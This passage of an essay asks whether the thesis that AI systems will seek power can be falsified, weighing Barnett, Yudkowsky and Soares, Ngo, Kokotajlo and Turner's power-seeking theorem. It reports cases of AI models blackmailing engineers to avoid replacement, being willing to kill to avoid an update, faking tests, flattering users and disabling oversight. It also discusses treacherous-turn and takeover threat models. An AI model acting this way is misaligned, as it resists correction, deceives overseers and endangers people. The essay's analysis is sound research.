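The rest of the charge has the same uncertainty. If the theory predicts plots, then finding none is evidence against it, and Barnett and colleagues treat it that way. But no evidence could count against a theory that fits all possible evidence. Their charge makes better sense as a complaint that the theory has natural consequences for today's systems, but its defenders don't accept those consequences as tests of it. Freud, as Grünbaum describes him, was in a similar position because his theory ruled something out and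 he found a way around it.

### Six cases and two theories

Barnett and colleagues think the book's closest thing to an empirical argument is a list on its website, in *Aren’t developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?* The third column below compares each case with the means Bostrom listed.

| System | Behaviour | Convergent means it resembles |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4, from the company Anthropic | Blackmail, forged legal documents, secret notes to itself, attempts to write self-spreading malware | Self-preservation |
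| Ten models in a scenario that Anthropic invented | Nine were willing, or acted as if willing, to kill a person to avoid an update | Self-preservation, keeping present goals |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Cheating on programming tasks by faking tests | None |
| Grok, from the company xAI | Antisemitic outbursts under the name "MechaHitler" | None |
| ChatGPT | Extreme flattery after an update | None |
| Various chatbots | Encouraging users' delusions | None |

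Yudkowsky and Soares say the list looks just like what an "alien drives" theory predicts. According to this theory, training gives an AI strange motives that lead to helpful behavior in ordinary conditions but not in unusual ones, so observers should look at the unusual ones.

Barnett and colleagues answer that all six cases, including the one involving Hitler, are distinctly human. They think a "human drives" theory fits them better, and they add that such behaviour is rare in AI systems, as it is in people.

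S.K., who published a point-by-point reply to the essay, disputes this with examples of AI behavior that few people would show. GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, took on a persona obsessed with spirals and had users post messages about it. Grok became "MechaHitler" after its developers reportedly told it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims that it could support, an instruction that would not turn most people into Nazis. S.K. also doubts that human drives in an AI would be reassuring, since ordinary Germans came to support a genocidal government.

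Neither side said beforehand what would count as an alien motive. People have done most bad things at some time, so almost any misdeed by an AI can be called human, and it can also be called alien because a computer program committed it. The "human drives" theory is therefore as hard to contradict as the one it is meant to replace. Barnett and colleagues don't say how often a system with human motives should blackmail, cheat or flatter, or in what circumstances. If they did, their theory might rule something out.

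Only two of the six cases look like power-seeking, and those two can't settle this dispute because of instrumental convergence. An AI with human goals and an AI with alien ones would both have a reason to blackmail the engineer who was about to replace it, so the blackmail is weak evidence about which kind of goals the AI has.

Such behaviour may not even show that the AI was reasoning from goals to means. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) point out that language models learn from text full of people deceiving one another and scheming for power, and could copy what they find there. A model might blackmail someone because threatened characters in stories do so, rather than because it has worked out that survival would serve its goal. Instrumental convergence predicts the behaviour for the second reason, but the behaviour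 alone doesn't show which reason applies.

### Which points reach instrumental convergence

Barnett and colleagues never name instrumental convergence, but one step of the argument they attack depends on it. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that training will give AI systems goals nobody intended, that systems pursuing almost any such goals would do things fatal to humans, and that superintelligent systems would succeed. The second claim needs instrumental convergence because it is hard to see why an AI with some obscure goal would harm anyone unless it sought resources or security to achieve that goal.

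Most of the essay is about an earlier step in the argument, which goals an AI will have. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training to evolution, which produced humans who enjoy ice cream and use contraception. Barnett and colleagues reject the comparison because natural selection acts only on the genome, which contains little of what ends up in a brain, whereas training adjusts every connection in an artificial network. They therefore expect AIs to end up with roughly the motives developers train for. A reader on the forum objected that developers adjust those connections through a simple scoring rule and a standard update procedure, which would fit easily into DNA. Neither view refutes instrumental convergence, because it is a claim about what agents do given almost any goals.

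Another reader called the alien preferences a red herring, arguing that a human who became superintelligent would also be dangerous simply for wanting different things from everyone else. A defender of the essay replied that this was no longer Yudkowsky and Soares's argument. That seems right, but the reader's argument depends more on instrumental convergence than theirs does. If the AI's goals need not be strange, nearly all the danger has to come from the means it would use to pursue ordinary goals.

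The "human drives" theory does bear on the stronger versions of the thesis. Thorstad separates three claims: that power would help most goals (Goal Realization), that most agents will seek it (Goal Pursuit), and that they will seek it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity (Catastrophic Goal Pursuit). Human behavior is consistent with the first two, since nearly everyone wants a salary. But hardly anyone tries to rule the world, and Thorstad thinks this is partly because most people find the prospect unappealing, not only because they would fail. If AI systems did inherit human drives, that would be a reason to doubt Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, though S.K.'s point about Germany suggests this is only limited reassurance.

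Critics of power-seeking forecasts complain that believers read goals into behaviour, explain good behaviour away, put off testing the forecasts, and predicted nothing in advance. Any one of these complaints could be true of a forecaster without the others being true.

### Reading goals into behaviour

Summerfield and colleagues compare research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that developers don't want, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. A chimpanzee named Washoe learned 132 signs and, on first seeing a swan, signed "water bird". Her trainers took such combinations as evidence of real language. Then the psychologist Herbert Terrace recorded every exchange between his own chimpanzee, Nim, and its trainers, and found that the trainers were prompting Nim without realizing it. Nim's most famous "sentence" was sixteen signs long and repeatedly demanded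 an orange.

The trainers didn't consider a rival explanation. A chimpanzee that makes signs roughly at random until food arrives will sometimes produce a striking pair, and an observer who records only the striking pairs will conclude that it combines signs creatively. Summerfield and colleagues see the same weaknesses in work on scheming, which they define to include power-seeking: memorable anecdotes, few control conditions and language that assumes a mind with intentions. In one experiment they describe, researchers told a model to achieve a goal at all costs. If a model disables an oversight mechanism after being told this, it may be choosing a means to its goal, or it may be obeying an emphatic instruction.

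These critics think there are good theoretical reasons to look for power-seeking, but that the research so far is too weak to support strong claims either way. They do not conclude that power-seeking is untestable, so better experiments could answer their criticisms.

One reader of Barnett and colleagues complained on a forum that whenever researchers produce dangerous behaviour, critics call the setting artificial, although the researchers only wanted to show that the behaviour was plausible. This is a fair defence of the experiments but a weaker defence of the thesis, since "an AI may seek power" rules nothing out, and showing that something is possible doesn't show that most agents will do it. The complaint also counts against critics who would dismiss every demonstration as staged, because no experiment could contradict their view.

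A subtler problem remains even when an agent has goals. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) concludes that there is some truth in calling power a convergent goal, but that the idea may have "limited predictive utility", because an agent's options can't always be ranked by power without substantive information about its final goals. Suppose an AI can gain control of either a bank or a laboratory. The laboratory may offer more power to an AI that wants to cure a disease, and the bank to one that wants to build a city. An observer who infers the goal from the choice can say in either case that the AI took the more powerful option. To make a forecast, the observer would have to rank the options before seeing the choice.

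### Explaining good behaviour away

Yudkowsky and Soares write that AI being useful to most people most of the time "is not in tension with" their theory. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, also on the book's website, they warn that acting nice 95 percent of the time does not make an AI 95 percent nice, because many different motives could produce that behavior.

How reasonable this is depends on what sort of good behaviour they discount. Thorstad used an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a superintelligence is told to cure cancer quickly and gives everyone tumours so that it can run more trials. He asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligence with that one aim, then asked if it would give everyone tumours. It said it would not and gave moral reasons, which he took as a sign that language models understand instructions too well to make such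 mistakes.

Yudkowsky and Soares have a good reply to evidence of this kind. They observe that chatbots readily say it is harmful to feed a person's delusions, yet some have gone on to do it. So what a model says about a situation is a poor guide to what it does in it. This reply is more than an excuse, because anyone can test it by comparing a model's answers with its conduct.

But Barnett and colleagues rely mostly on what models routinely do with real tools. S.K. explains this differently. When S.K. wrote, no known model could take over the world or survive without people, so a model that destroyed humanity would have gained nothing. This explains well why models haven't attempted takeovers, but it doesn't cover smaller acts, because a model too weak to defeat humanity could still benefit from extra money, computing time or access to other machines. Even with S.K.'s reply, evidence about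 these smaller acts could therefore refute the thesis, unless a defender adds that the model is also hiding its interest in them until it is stronger, as in what Bostrom calls a treacherous turn.

### Putting off the test

A Lawfare review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book notes that they aren't worried about any existing AI, but about hypothetical systems that would reason and plan far better than any human. Other writers postpone the test more casually. *Institutional AI* (2026), a paper on governing AI systems, reports that a review of the evidence found no clear example of full, intentional power-seeking. It says this is probably because present systems are "not yet sophisticated enough", not because the theory's predictions are wrong.

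That may well be true, but the same explanation could be given for every future failure to find power-seeking, unless its proponents specify how sophisticated a system must be for the theory to apply. If they set a threshold, the explanation would become an auxiliary assumption of the kind Popper allowed, because a system above the threshold that did not seek power would count against the theory.

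Tarsney's analysis offers a principled reason for some of the delay. He finds that instrumental convergence is more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, presumably because total control would serve almost any goal. But these are also the agents people would least want to test it on. Yudkowsky and Soares make the related point that engineers will get only one try.

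The most direct reply to the complaint came from a reader on the forum, who argued that the case for AI risk has to be logical rather than empirical. The reader saw good reasons to expect that, until systems are very capable, the dangerous behaviour won't appear or will be trivially easy to correct. If someone argues that a future technology implies a certain risk, the reader wrote, it is "silly" to respond that there's no empirical evidence.

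The reply is logically correct. An engineer can calculate that a bridge would collapse under a load nobody has placed on it, and no one should wait for the collapse. But the calculation can be trusted because other people have tested the strength of the steel. Barnett and colleagues allowed for such arguments when they asked that predictions follow from a theory supported by evidence. The reply therefore requires data for the premises instead of the conclusion, and whether it succeeds depends on the claim. Goal Realization needs little new data, since few people doubt that resources are useful for most purposes. Goal Pursuit also needs premises about how trained systems choose their actions, such as that they have lasting goals and act on them without being asked. Those premises are about how training works, and present systems can provide evidence on them.

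As another example, the reader said that if a person can think of a deceptive way for an AI to get through its training, a superhuman AI might think of it too. The reader was right that this is a reason for concern, but it gives us no reason to think the AI would want to use it.

### Nothing predicted in advance

Barnett had made this complaint in 2024, in the comments on *MIRI 2024 communications strategy*, a statement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work. He argued that anyone whose model justifies great confidence in catastrophe should be able to use it to make novel predictions about the years before it happens.

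Some people credit Yudkowsky's circle with having foreseen how modern AI systems misbehave. A commenter on the repost of Barnett and colleagues disagreed, citing a 1998 paper in which researchers trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle. They rewarded it for heading towards a goal but forgot to penalize it for heading away, so it rode in circles. Researchers therefore knew before MIRI existed that programs exploit badly chosen rewards, and by Popper's standard a successful prediction counts for little if people expected the result anyway. The example also isn't about power-seeking, because a program that circles for points has found an unintended way to score without gaining any power.

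Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who describes his views as similar to MIRI's but less extreme, answered Barnett that falsifiability is a relation between two theories. If "AI will kill everyone" and "AI will turn out well" predict the same observations until some date, neither can be tested against the other before then. In his view, someone who prefers the optimistic theory should say they found it more plausible to begin with, not that the pessimistic one is unfalsifiable.

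This is a good answer to anyone who takes "unfalsifiable" to mean "false". But it doesn't give the gloomy theory more content, and Popper used the word differently. For him, "there are white ravens" is unfalsifiable, even though a single white raven would refute its denial. Barnett would also deny that the theories agree about the present, since he thinks people who accept one of them should already expect plots.

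Barnett told Kokotajlo that he would not tend to call Kokotajlo's opinions "unfalsifiable", because Kokotajlo had often made detailed predictions about the next several years. Evidently, the charge can apply to one person and not to another who holds much the same view of AI risk. To that extent, the complaint is about which predictions forecasters are willing to write down, and they can answer it by recording more of them.

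Another commenter in the thread argued that MIRI's theory must have been testable all along, because MIRI's members seemed to have grown more confident over the years. If evidence made them more confident, different evidence would have had to make them less so. A reply pointed out, correctly, that a mathematician can learn something new without observing anything, and perhaps some of MIRI's confidence grew that way. But Yudkowsky and Soares can't say this about the six cases on their list, which they presented as observations that their theory predicts and its rival does not. If nobody had found any such behaviour, they should have become less confident.

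## The defenders' view: the end can be predicted although the steps cannot

Yudkowsky and Soares don't think their argument requires a forecast of the next few years. "Our predictions are about endpoints, not pathways," they write in *What if AI is developed only slowly*, a page on their book's website. For all they know, AI could become truly dangerous within six months, or the field could wait six years for a critical insight and need another six to develop it. They expect a catastrophe either way, because AI would keep improving and people could not keep up with it indefinitely. Hayek had defended predictions that leave out the details of an outcome, and theirs also leaves out the steps leading to it and the date.

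### When the end is easier to predict

Some outcomes are easier to predict than the events that lead up to them. A radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute has an even chance of decaying in each minute until it does. Nobody can say in which minute it will decay, but its chance of surviving sixty minutes in a row is about one in a billion billion. Chemists often know what stable mixture a reaction will settle into, though they can hardly observe the unstable compounds that form on the way. People who can't predict any particular move by Stockfish, a chess program much stronger than any human, can still be sure that it will beat them.

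Commenters offered these examples to Barnett in 2024, after he called the appeal to endpoints a "cop-out". He answered that chemists have strong evidence and good theory to support their belief in a final equilibrium, and that he had seen nothing comparable for AI. He thought the chess example left out too much, and asked why people and AIs would be playing a game that only one side can win, why all the AIs would be on the same side, and whether an AI would want to win.

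Yudkowsky and Soares need instrumental convergence to answer the last question. Everyone knows that Stockfish's programmers built it to win, but nobody knows what goals a future AI will have. If nearly all goals would give it a reason to take control of resources, a forecaster can expect a contest over resources anyway. Tarsney's finding that the thesis predicts more about agents within reach of near-absolute power also suggests that it should predict endings better than steps. But the chess comparison works only for someone who already accepts instrumental convergence, so it can't be evidence for it.

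One defender pointed out that scientists forecast the climate of 2100 without knowing the weather two months ahead. Another commenter replied that these scientists also forecast the climate of 2040 and 2070. An astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth may not know its colour but can say where in the sky it will appear before impact. The rule that predicts that an unstable atom will decay within the hour also predicts that about half of a large batch of such atoms will decay in the first minute, and physicists trust the rule because they have checked predictions like the second one. So forecasters may reasonably decline to answer most questions about the years before a catastrophe, but a theory good enough to predict the catastrophe should let them answer a few.

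A better counterexample was Leonardo da Vinci, who saw that birds fly and guessed that people could too, without foreseeing the inventions that would make it possible. Barnett accepted that a similar argument from human intelligence shows that superintelligence is possible. He disputed the claim that catastrophe is likely, which the argument doesn't establish.

### What Ngo asked for

In September 2021 Yudkowsky and Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who thought Yudkowsky too confident, argued in writing about whether Yudkowsky's theory had ever predicted anything. Ngo asked mainly about expected utility theory. Under this theory, an agent should multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability, add up the results for each action, and choose the action with the highest total. For example, an even chance of getting something worth 100 or nothing beats a certain 40, because half of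 100 is 50.

Yudkowsky believes that anything good at bringing about outcomes must choose its actions roughly by their expected results, whether or not it consciously puts numbers on those results. He calls this "consequentialism". If he is right that advanced AI will do this, instrumental convergence follows fairly directly, because a system that ranks plans by their results will prefer a plan that first secures the money or computers the rest of the plan needs.

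When Ngo asked for successful predictions, Yudkowsky offered the Apollo space programme as evidence. Evolution had shaped humans to run around the savanna, he said, and they also went to the moon. He argued that a simple ability to steer towards outcomes works far outside the conditions that produced it. Apollo is good evidence that human abilities extend far beyond the conditions they evolved in. But it was not a prediction, and language or large-scale cooperation could explain it just as well.

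Yudkowsky thought evidence should count just as much when people already have it. He imagined an evolutionary psychologist predicting that humans will enjoy activities associated with reproduction, such as orgasms, and a sceptic objecting that this is just common sense. He said it is still a prediction of evolutionary theory, because without evolution organisms might as easily have wanted to roll down hills. He thought deep theories seldom impress people with new predictions because people have usually already made the same predictions on shallower grounds.

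Ngo agreed that fitting known facts counts for something. But people have often overestimated how well a beautiful theory fits the facts they already have, and he thought advance predictions were about the only reliable protection against this. He also found it strange that a theory with such strong implications about things nobody can check yet should imply so little that people can check now.

Yudkowsky then made an advance prediction that a large network trained until it solves many novel problems will tend to put weights on outcomes and on possible futures, and to divide limited resources among conflicting plans by multiplying the two. He qualified this with "by default, usually, roughly". Still, researchers could look for such weights in systems they can build and examine before any catastrophe, so the prediction partly meets Barnett's later demand. But Ngo had asked for successful predictions,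 and in 2021 this was not yet one.

Ngo explained his worry more clearly in the comments on the transcript. He feared that expected utility theory, which is exact in certain artificial problems, becomes only a metaphor when people apply it to minds in general. He compared this to saying that the economy obeys fluid dynamics because money flows and markets can be turbulent. It is hard to say how that claim is wrong, because nobody knows what it implies. An impressive advance prediction would have been a sign that expected utility theory was more than a metaphor.

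### What Yudkowsky's model forbids

Yudkowsky insisted to Ngo that "there is something forbidden in my model that is not forbidden in yours." He didn't say what it was, but they were discussing Ngo's suspicion that the arguments about consequentialism might not apply to the AIs that matter. Soares, who was also taking part, later said he thought the disagreement was about whether "non-scary cognition" could end the acute risk period, the years in which somebody might build a catastrophic AI.

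Yudkowsky's view therefore forbids an AI that is capable enough to end that period but doesn't do the outcome-driven planning that would make it dangerous itself. Such an AI might, for example, give people a way to stop reckless projects everywhere. Soares also suggested framing the disagreement differently, so that Yudkowsky's view forbids a long stretch of years in which researchers study AIs that don't yet plan in the dangerous way and learn enough from them to control the ones that do.

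Yudkowsky's prohibition has real content, because Ngo thought something like the excluded outcome might happen, whereas no one thought Hayek's winged foals might be born. But if people call an AI's thinking "scary" whenever the AI accomplishes enough, no AI could break the rule. To test the rule, they would need a way to recognize dangerous planning without first looking at how much the AI had achieved.

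Yudkowsky's own record is a reason for caution about even a well-argued claim that something can't happen. In 2008 he debated the economist Robin Hanson about whether AI could become vastly more capable by repeatedly improving itself. Deep learning came first, and developers got powerful systems largely by using far more computing power. Yudkowsky told Ngo that his argument about self-improvement was still correct, but that he had never meant it to explain how AI would reach human level, and something else had happened earlier. He compared the situation to a company that worries about serving a million users and then fails because it can't hire programmers.

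Ngo replied that such an argument also depends on the assumption that nothing else will make it irrelevant. If that assumption is false, the argument is wrong even if its reasoning about self-improvement is sound. Yudkowsky agreed and said he had learned to state such assumptions explicitly. Forecasts of endpoints depend on this assumption more than most forecasts do, because something else could happen at any of the many steps they leave undescribed.

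### An engine that seems to beat the limit

One commenter on the transcript compared Yudkowsky's theory with thermodynamics. A heat engine takes heat from something hot, turns part of it into work and releases the rest to something cold. The largest fraction it can turn into work is 1 − C/H, where H and C are the hot and cold temperatures measured from absolute zero. With steam at 600 kelvins and surroundings at 300, the limit is one half. Suppose an inventor demonstrates an engine that takes in 1,000 joules of heat at these temperatures and delivers 600 joules of work. Physicists will look for a hidden source of the extra 100 joules, such as a battery in the base, rather than give up thermodynamics. The commenter added that enough such engines would eventually be convincing, as would a new theory that explained both them and the old observations.

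Another commenter defended this confidence by comparing it to confidence in the conservation of energy, which follows from the deeper fact that the laws of physics stay the same over time. The commenter argued that anyone who doubts conservation must find a fault in the derivation or in what physicists believe about those laws, and that asking for more advance predictions looks like a way to avoid that work. Critics of Yudkowsky, on this view, should likewise say where his reasoning about agents goes wrong.

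That is a fair demand, but physicists don't rely on the derivation alone. The limit on heat engines is a number, and engineers have been trying to get more out of their engines for two centuries. If an engine seemed to produce 100 joules too many, there would be only a few possible hidden sources to check. Nobody has a comparable record for AI, or a comparable list of hidden causes. Yudkowsky claimed less for his theory than the commenter did. He told Ngo that if this were thermodynamics, he would just say that people were proposing a perpetual motion machine, and that would end the discussion. Instead, he tried to stay alert for a "miracle", and put the chance of one saving humanity below 10 percent, largely because people seemed so unprepared to take advantage of it.

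The same commenter gave a more extreme example, addition. Nobody can imagine a universe in which two and two make five, yet a litre of water mixed with a litre of alcohol makes noticeably less than two litres. The mistake is in assuming that the volumes of these liquids add, not in the arithmetic. Adam Shimi, an AI safety researcher in the thread, similarly argued that a deep theory can be beyond dispute and still be the wrong one for a given subject. Expected utility theory could be correct mathematics and still describe a trained network poorly. Yudkowsky came close to agreeing when he wrote that Ngo should be asking how anyone knows that the real thing resembles the abstraction.

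### Wentworth's bacteria

John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, gave Ngo a more definite prediction in the same thread. Bacteria need various resources, including amino acids, membrane lipids, and energy, which they carry in a molecule called ATP. They can often convert one substance into another and back. Wentworth predicted that at any given time a biologist could assign each substance a value such that the cell suppresses every reaction that uses up more value than it produces. He counted this as an advance prediction because he had seen no experimental results on it.

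For example, suppose a cell can turn substance A into B without using energy, but turning B back into A uses one unit of energy. If the first reaction is running, B must be worth at least as much as A. If the second is also running, A must be worth at least as much as B plus the unit of energy. Both can be true only if energy is worth nothing to the cell. A cell that needs energy and runs both reactions at once therefore contradicts the prediction, whatever values the biologist assigns to A and B.

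Wentworth expected occasional exceptions. He wrote that if the prediction failed, biologists would probably have discovered something interesting, such as a useful function that nobody had understood. Shimi complained that this sounded as if a false prediction would not count against the theory, and that neither Wentworth nor Yudkowsky had offered any way of showing it wrong. Wentworth replied that the search for a hidden function also tests the theory. If biologists investigate an anomaly and find nothing new, he said, that is "a very big strike against expected utility theory".

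This answers the complaint as Shimi put it. Before anyone had looked, Wentworth named an observation that would count against the theory, much as an astronomer does by proposing an unseen planet. But he didn't say when biologists should stop looking, so a determined defender could always propose one more function. Biochemists already know of pairs of reactions, called futile cycles, that undo each other and waste energy, and they have suggested that some of these produce useful heat or let a cell respond faster.

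An experiment could limit this search. Biologists could disable the cycle by altering the bacterium's genes, then compare its growth with that of unaltered bacteria in the species' normal conditions. If the altered bacteria did at least as well every time, the cycle would look like waste, and continuing to search would be unreasonable. With a stopping rule like this, Wentworth's prediction could be refuted.

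Testing this prediction would still reveal little about AI. Biologists who have never heard of expected utility theory also expect natural selection to eliminate waste, and Wentworth called his predictions trivial for anyone who understands the theory deeply. He also thinks that a system can have consistent values, in the sense of his prediction, without being consequentialist, and vice versa. A bacterium might allocate its ATP perfectly without planning anything. So a successful prediction would not show that trained AIs will plan, let alone seek power. If the prediction failed, defenders of the power-seeking forecast could keep their forecast by pointing out that bacteria don't plan.

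### Are the optimists equally untested?

Kokotajlo saw falsifiability as a relation between two theories, which led him to claim that the relation is symmetric, so the optimists' theory is as untested as the pessimists'. He accused critics of using the charge of unfalsifiability as a rhetorical cudgel when their opponents could equally well use it against them.

Kokotajlo illustrated this with a cartoon dog sitting in a burning room. People who warn that the dog will die predict that the fire will spread and the room will get hotter. These predictions distinguish them from people who expect the fire to go out, but not from people who expect it to spread without killing the dog. In the same way, Kokotajlo said, AI pessimists had made plenty of testable predictions that distinguished them from people who thought human-level AI was impossible in their lifetimes, but none that distinguished them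 from optimists who also expected it.

Kokotajlo's idea is easiest to assess with a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of an observation under one theory divided by its probability under the other. If the ratio is 1, the observation favours neither theory. If two theories give every observation the same probability, Kokotajlo is right that they are equally untested against each other.

Another commenter, Martin Randall, replied that this is not what people usually mean by falsifiability. He imagined three theories: that the sky is green, that it is not green, and that it could be either. A blue sky refutes the first and a green sky would refute the second, but no colour could refute the third. If the third theory gives green an even chance, a blue sky is twice as probable under the second theory as under the third, so seeing one favours the second, which ruled out green.

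The same can happen with AI. Suppose an optimist gives a 90 percent chance that next year's tests of a new system will find no attempt to access other computers without authorization, and a pessimist who prefers not to discuss intermediate steps gives it 50 percent. If the testers find no attempt, the likelihood ratio is 1.8 in the optimist's favour. If they find one, it is 5 in the pessimist's favour. The optimist risks more. A pessimist who refused to give any number would risk nothing, and couldn't claim to have made the same prediction as the optimist.

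Kokotajlo objected that the usual definition of falsifiability is too strict, because physicists' theories of the universe allow a tiny chance of almost any observation, so nothing strictly contradicts them. Popper had already faced this problem with coin tosses. He treated extremely improbable results as ruled out, and that solution works here too.

Randall also looked at MIRI's first blog post, from 2007, and found predictions that an AI can make money, be charismatic and prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. He thought they had aged very well but had been unfalsifiable. Years of failed attempts would not have contradicted the claim that an AI can prove the hypothesis. Kokotajlo's complaint is fair against critics who make no predictions of their own, but the lack of rival predictions doesn't make the pessimists' theory rule out any more outcomes.

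### Only one try

Another reason defenders don't offer a decisive test is that running it could kill everyone. In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, Yudkowsky compares building superintelligence to launching a space probe. The engineers of the Mars Observer knew the relevant physics and could learn from earlier probes, but they lost contact with it three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. The most likely explanation is that fuel and oxidizer had leaked and built up during eleven months in zero gravity, which nobody could fully reproduce on Earth.

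Yudkowsky argues that the difference between test and use is much larger with superintelligence, and that "there just isn't a nonlethal way to test out lethal levels" of it. An AI that can't defeat humanity has reasons to behave that an AI able to win would lack. He says that lending someone ten dollars doesn't show whether you could trust them with a billion. He and Soares apply the same argument to gradual progress in *Do you see alignment as all-or-nothing?*, writing that AIs weak enough to study safely will unavoidably differ in many critical ways from the first ones too powerful to stop.

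In *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak disputes the idea of a single threshold. That book compares AI development to climbing a ladder in the dark, where each rung brings a reward until the top one explodes and kills everyone. Barak says experience with AI so far doesn't suggest that the world is like this. Another critic observed that existing systems are fairly general but far too weak to disempower humanity, and that their abilities have grown in steps. People should therefore get many attempts at making general AI safe, and learn from each, before any system is stronger than the rest of humanity combined.

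Yudkowsky answers that gradual change doesn't bring a second chance. In 1940 German battalions came through the Ardennes forest one after another, and France still fell before it could rebuild its defences. He is right that lessons from one stage may fail at the next, but they may also hold. As one commenter put it, a machine built in America usually works in Australia. How far lessons from weaker AIs apply to stronger ones is a matter of degree, which researchers can't determine from stories about space probes and wars.

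Researchers can study the question as AIs become more powerful. Just as a cautious lender who has lent someone ten dollars would try a thousand and then a million before lending a billion, researchers can give AIs chances to gain a little money or computing time, then chances to gain more, with better odds of success, and see whether the AIs take them more often. Even a weak AI could use such gains, so the forecast should have consequences at these intermediate levels of power.

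The danger of the final test is a good reason not to run it, but it is not evidence that the test would go badly. Someone can sensibly refuse to cross an untried bridge without believing that it will collapse. A result other than disaster could also settle the matter. According to Soares's account of the disagreement, Yudkowsky told Ngo that his model forbids an AI that ends the dangerous period without dangerous planning. If an AI did that, people would be alive to see that he had been wrong.

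## What each version of the thesis forbids

Yudkowsky's prohibition is one of several claims that people defend under the name of instrumental convergence. They range from "money is useful for most purposes" to "most superintelligent agents would take control of the world from humanity". These claims rule out very different things, so some can be unfalsifiable even if others are not.

### Useful, wanted, or taken at any cost

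Thorstad splits Bostrom's definition into three claims. Goal Realization is about what would help achieve most goals, Goal Pursuit is about what most agents will seek, and Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is about how far they will go to get it.

Thorstad wants money but would not rob a bank. Watching him for years without seeing a robbery would provide evidence against the claim that he will take money by any means, but no evidence that money is useless to him.

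Gallow makes a similar distinction in *Instrumental Divergence*. Being a billionaire might help Gallow achieve many ends, but Gallow is unlikely to try to become one, because the attempt would take too much time and could fail. Some people reply that gaining power would have few drawbacks for a superintelligence. Gallow answers that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so the reply assumes something about the agent's desires. This answer is only partly convincing, because greater ability should reduce the time an attempt takes and the risk of failure, whatever the agent wants.

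Catastrophic Goal Pursuit implies Goal Pursuit, much as "the orbit is a circle" implies "the orbit is an ellipse". If most agents of some kind turn down power, that counts against both claims about those agents. Finding that most of them take a little power when they give up little to get it would support Goal Pursuit, but would not show whether the catastrophic claim is true.

Goal Realization may forbid nothing, depending on what "power" means. Gallow points out that if it means the ability to pursue one's ends effectively and without giving anything up, power is useful by definition, but only in the sense that free birthday candles are. If power means having more options, the claim could be false, since more options take longer to consider and may make other people resentful. Nate Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that defenders also need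 an account of what it means to "promote" a goal, and doubts that existing accounts support the dangerous form of the thesis.

Even after settling these terms, a defender has to say how to count goals, because "most goals" has no definite meaning otherwise. Gallow proves that whenever two acts have different expected consequences, infinitely many possible desires favour one act and infinitely many favour the other. The mathematical versions of the thesis are attempts to supply a way of counting.

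### A proof about shuffled rewards

The best-known proof is in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019). An agent moves among a finite number of states, such as the rooms of a building, and collects a numerical reward in each, set by a reward function. The agent is optimal, meaning that it always acts to collect as much reward as possible, though it may count later rewards for less than earlier ones. A patient agent hardly discounts later rewards.

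In their sense, a state gives an agent power if the agent could do well from there under many different reward functions. They define it as

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V(s, γ) is the most reward the agent could collect starting from state s, R(s) is the reward for being in s, and E is the average over reward functions. They subtract R(s) because the agent can't change its starting state. The discount rate γ is close to 1 for a patient agent, and the fraction in front turns the total into an average per step.

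Suppose each state's reward is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. An agent in the shutdown state stays there forever, so its power is the average reward, 1/2. An agent that can either stay where it is or move to one other state and stay there gets the higher of two rewards, which averages 2/3.

These figures depend on which reward functions go into the average. If the only one rewards being off, the shutdown state has the most power. Turner and colleagues deal with this by shuffling a reward function's numbers among the states in every possible way and counting how many of the shuffled versions favour each option. "Most reward functions favour A over B" then means that, for any starting reward function, at least as many of its shuffled versions favour A as favour B.

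In a simple example, a patient agent stands in a hallway with doors to four rooms and a fifth door to shutdown. It can't wait in the hallway. It can stay in any room or leave it, but it can't leave shutdown. If the five places behind the doors have rewards of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 in some order, the agent will go to the place worth 5 and stay there. The 5 falls on shutdown in 24 of the 120 possible arrangements, so the agent avoids shutdown in the other 96, or four in five. With 99 rooms, the share would be 99 in 100.

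By the same count, the 5 falls outside the first room in four arrangements out of five, so agents tend not to settle in that room either. Shutdown is different because an agent can't pass through it to reach somewhere better. Turner and colleagues apply this to Pac-Man, in which ghosts end the game by catching the player. They show that most reward functions would make a patient player stay alive, even though most of those functions are nothing like the game's real scoring.

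The theorem does not forbid any observable behavior. Suppose someone builds the hallway and puts a robot in it, and the robot goes straight through the fifth door. This would not contradict the theorem, because the robot may have one of the 24 arrangements, may not be maximizing anything, or may not know where the door leads. A hundred such robots would not contradict it either, because the theorem counts arrangements without specifying how often designers or training produce each one. Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that some may be more likely than others in practice.

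To get a forecast, a defender has to add the premises that real agents choose nearly optimally and that they are about as likely to end up with one arrangement as with another. In the hallway example, the forecast is then that four in five agents will avoid shutdown, which is more specific than Bostrom's "many intelligent agents." That forecast could prove false, but the error would then be in the added premises, not the proof.

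### What shuffling leaves out

Thorstad disputes the premise that an agent could as easily have ended up with one arrangement of values as another. In his example, he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Someone with the two numbers swapped would like robbery and hate helping, but it doesn't follow that Thorstad could easily have become that person. If he also considers blackmailing her, at −150, and murdering her, at −500, the share of arrangements that rank a crime highest rises from a half to three quarters, but he is no more likely to commit one.

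He thinks much the same is true of an intelligent machine that can learn about morality, even imperfectly, from reasonably well-chosen training. The old lady example shows that a count of arrangements is not a probability, but showing that training will give machines good values requires evidence about training.

Another of Thorstad's examples shows how much the count depends on the description of the choice. He replaces the shutdown state with Dreamland, a closed network of states where the agent does something harmless, such as counting sheep, and never leaves. If Dreamland has sixteen states and the hallway still has four rooms, the highest reward falls in Dreamland in sixteen cases out of twenty. The method that predicted that four in five agents would resist shutdown now predicts that four in five will choose Dreamland.

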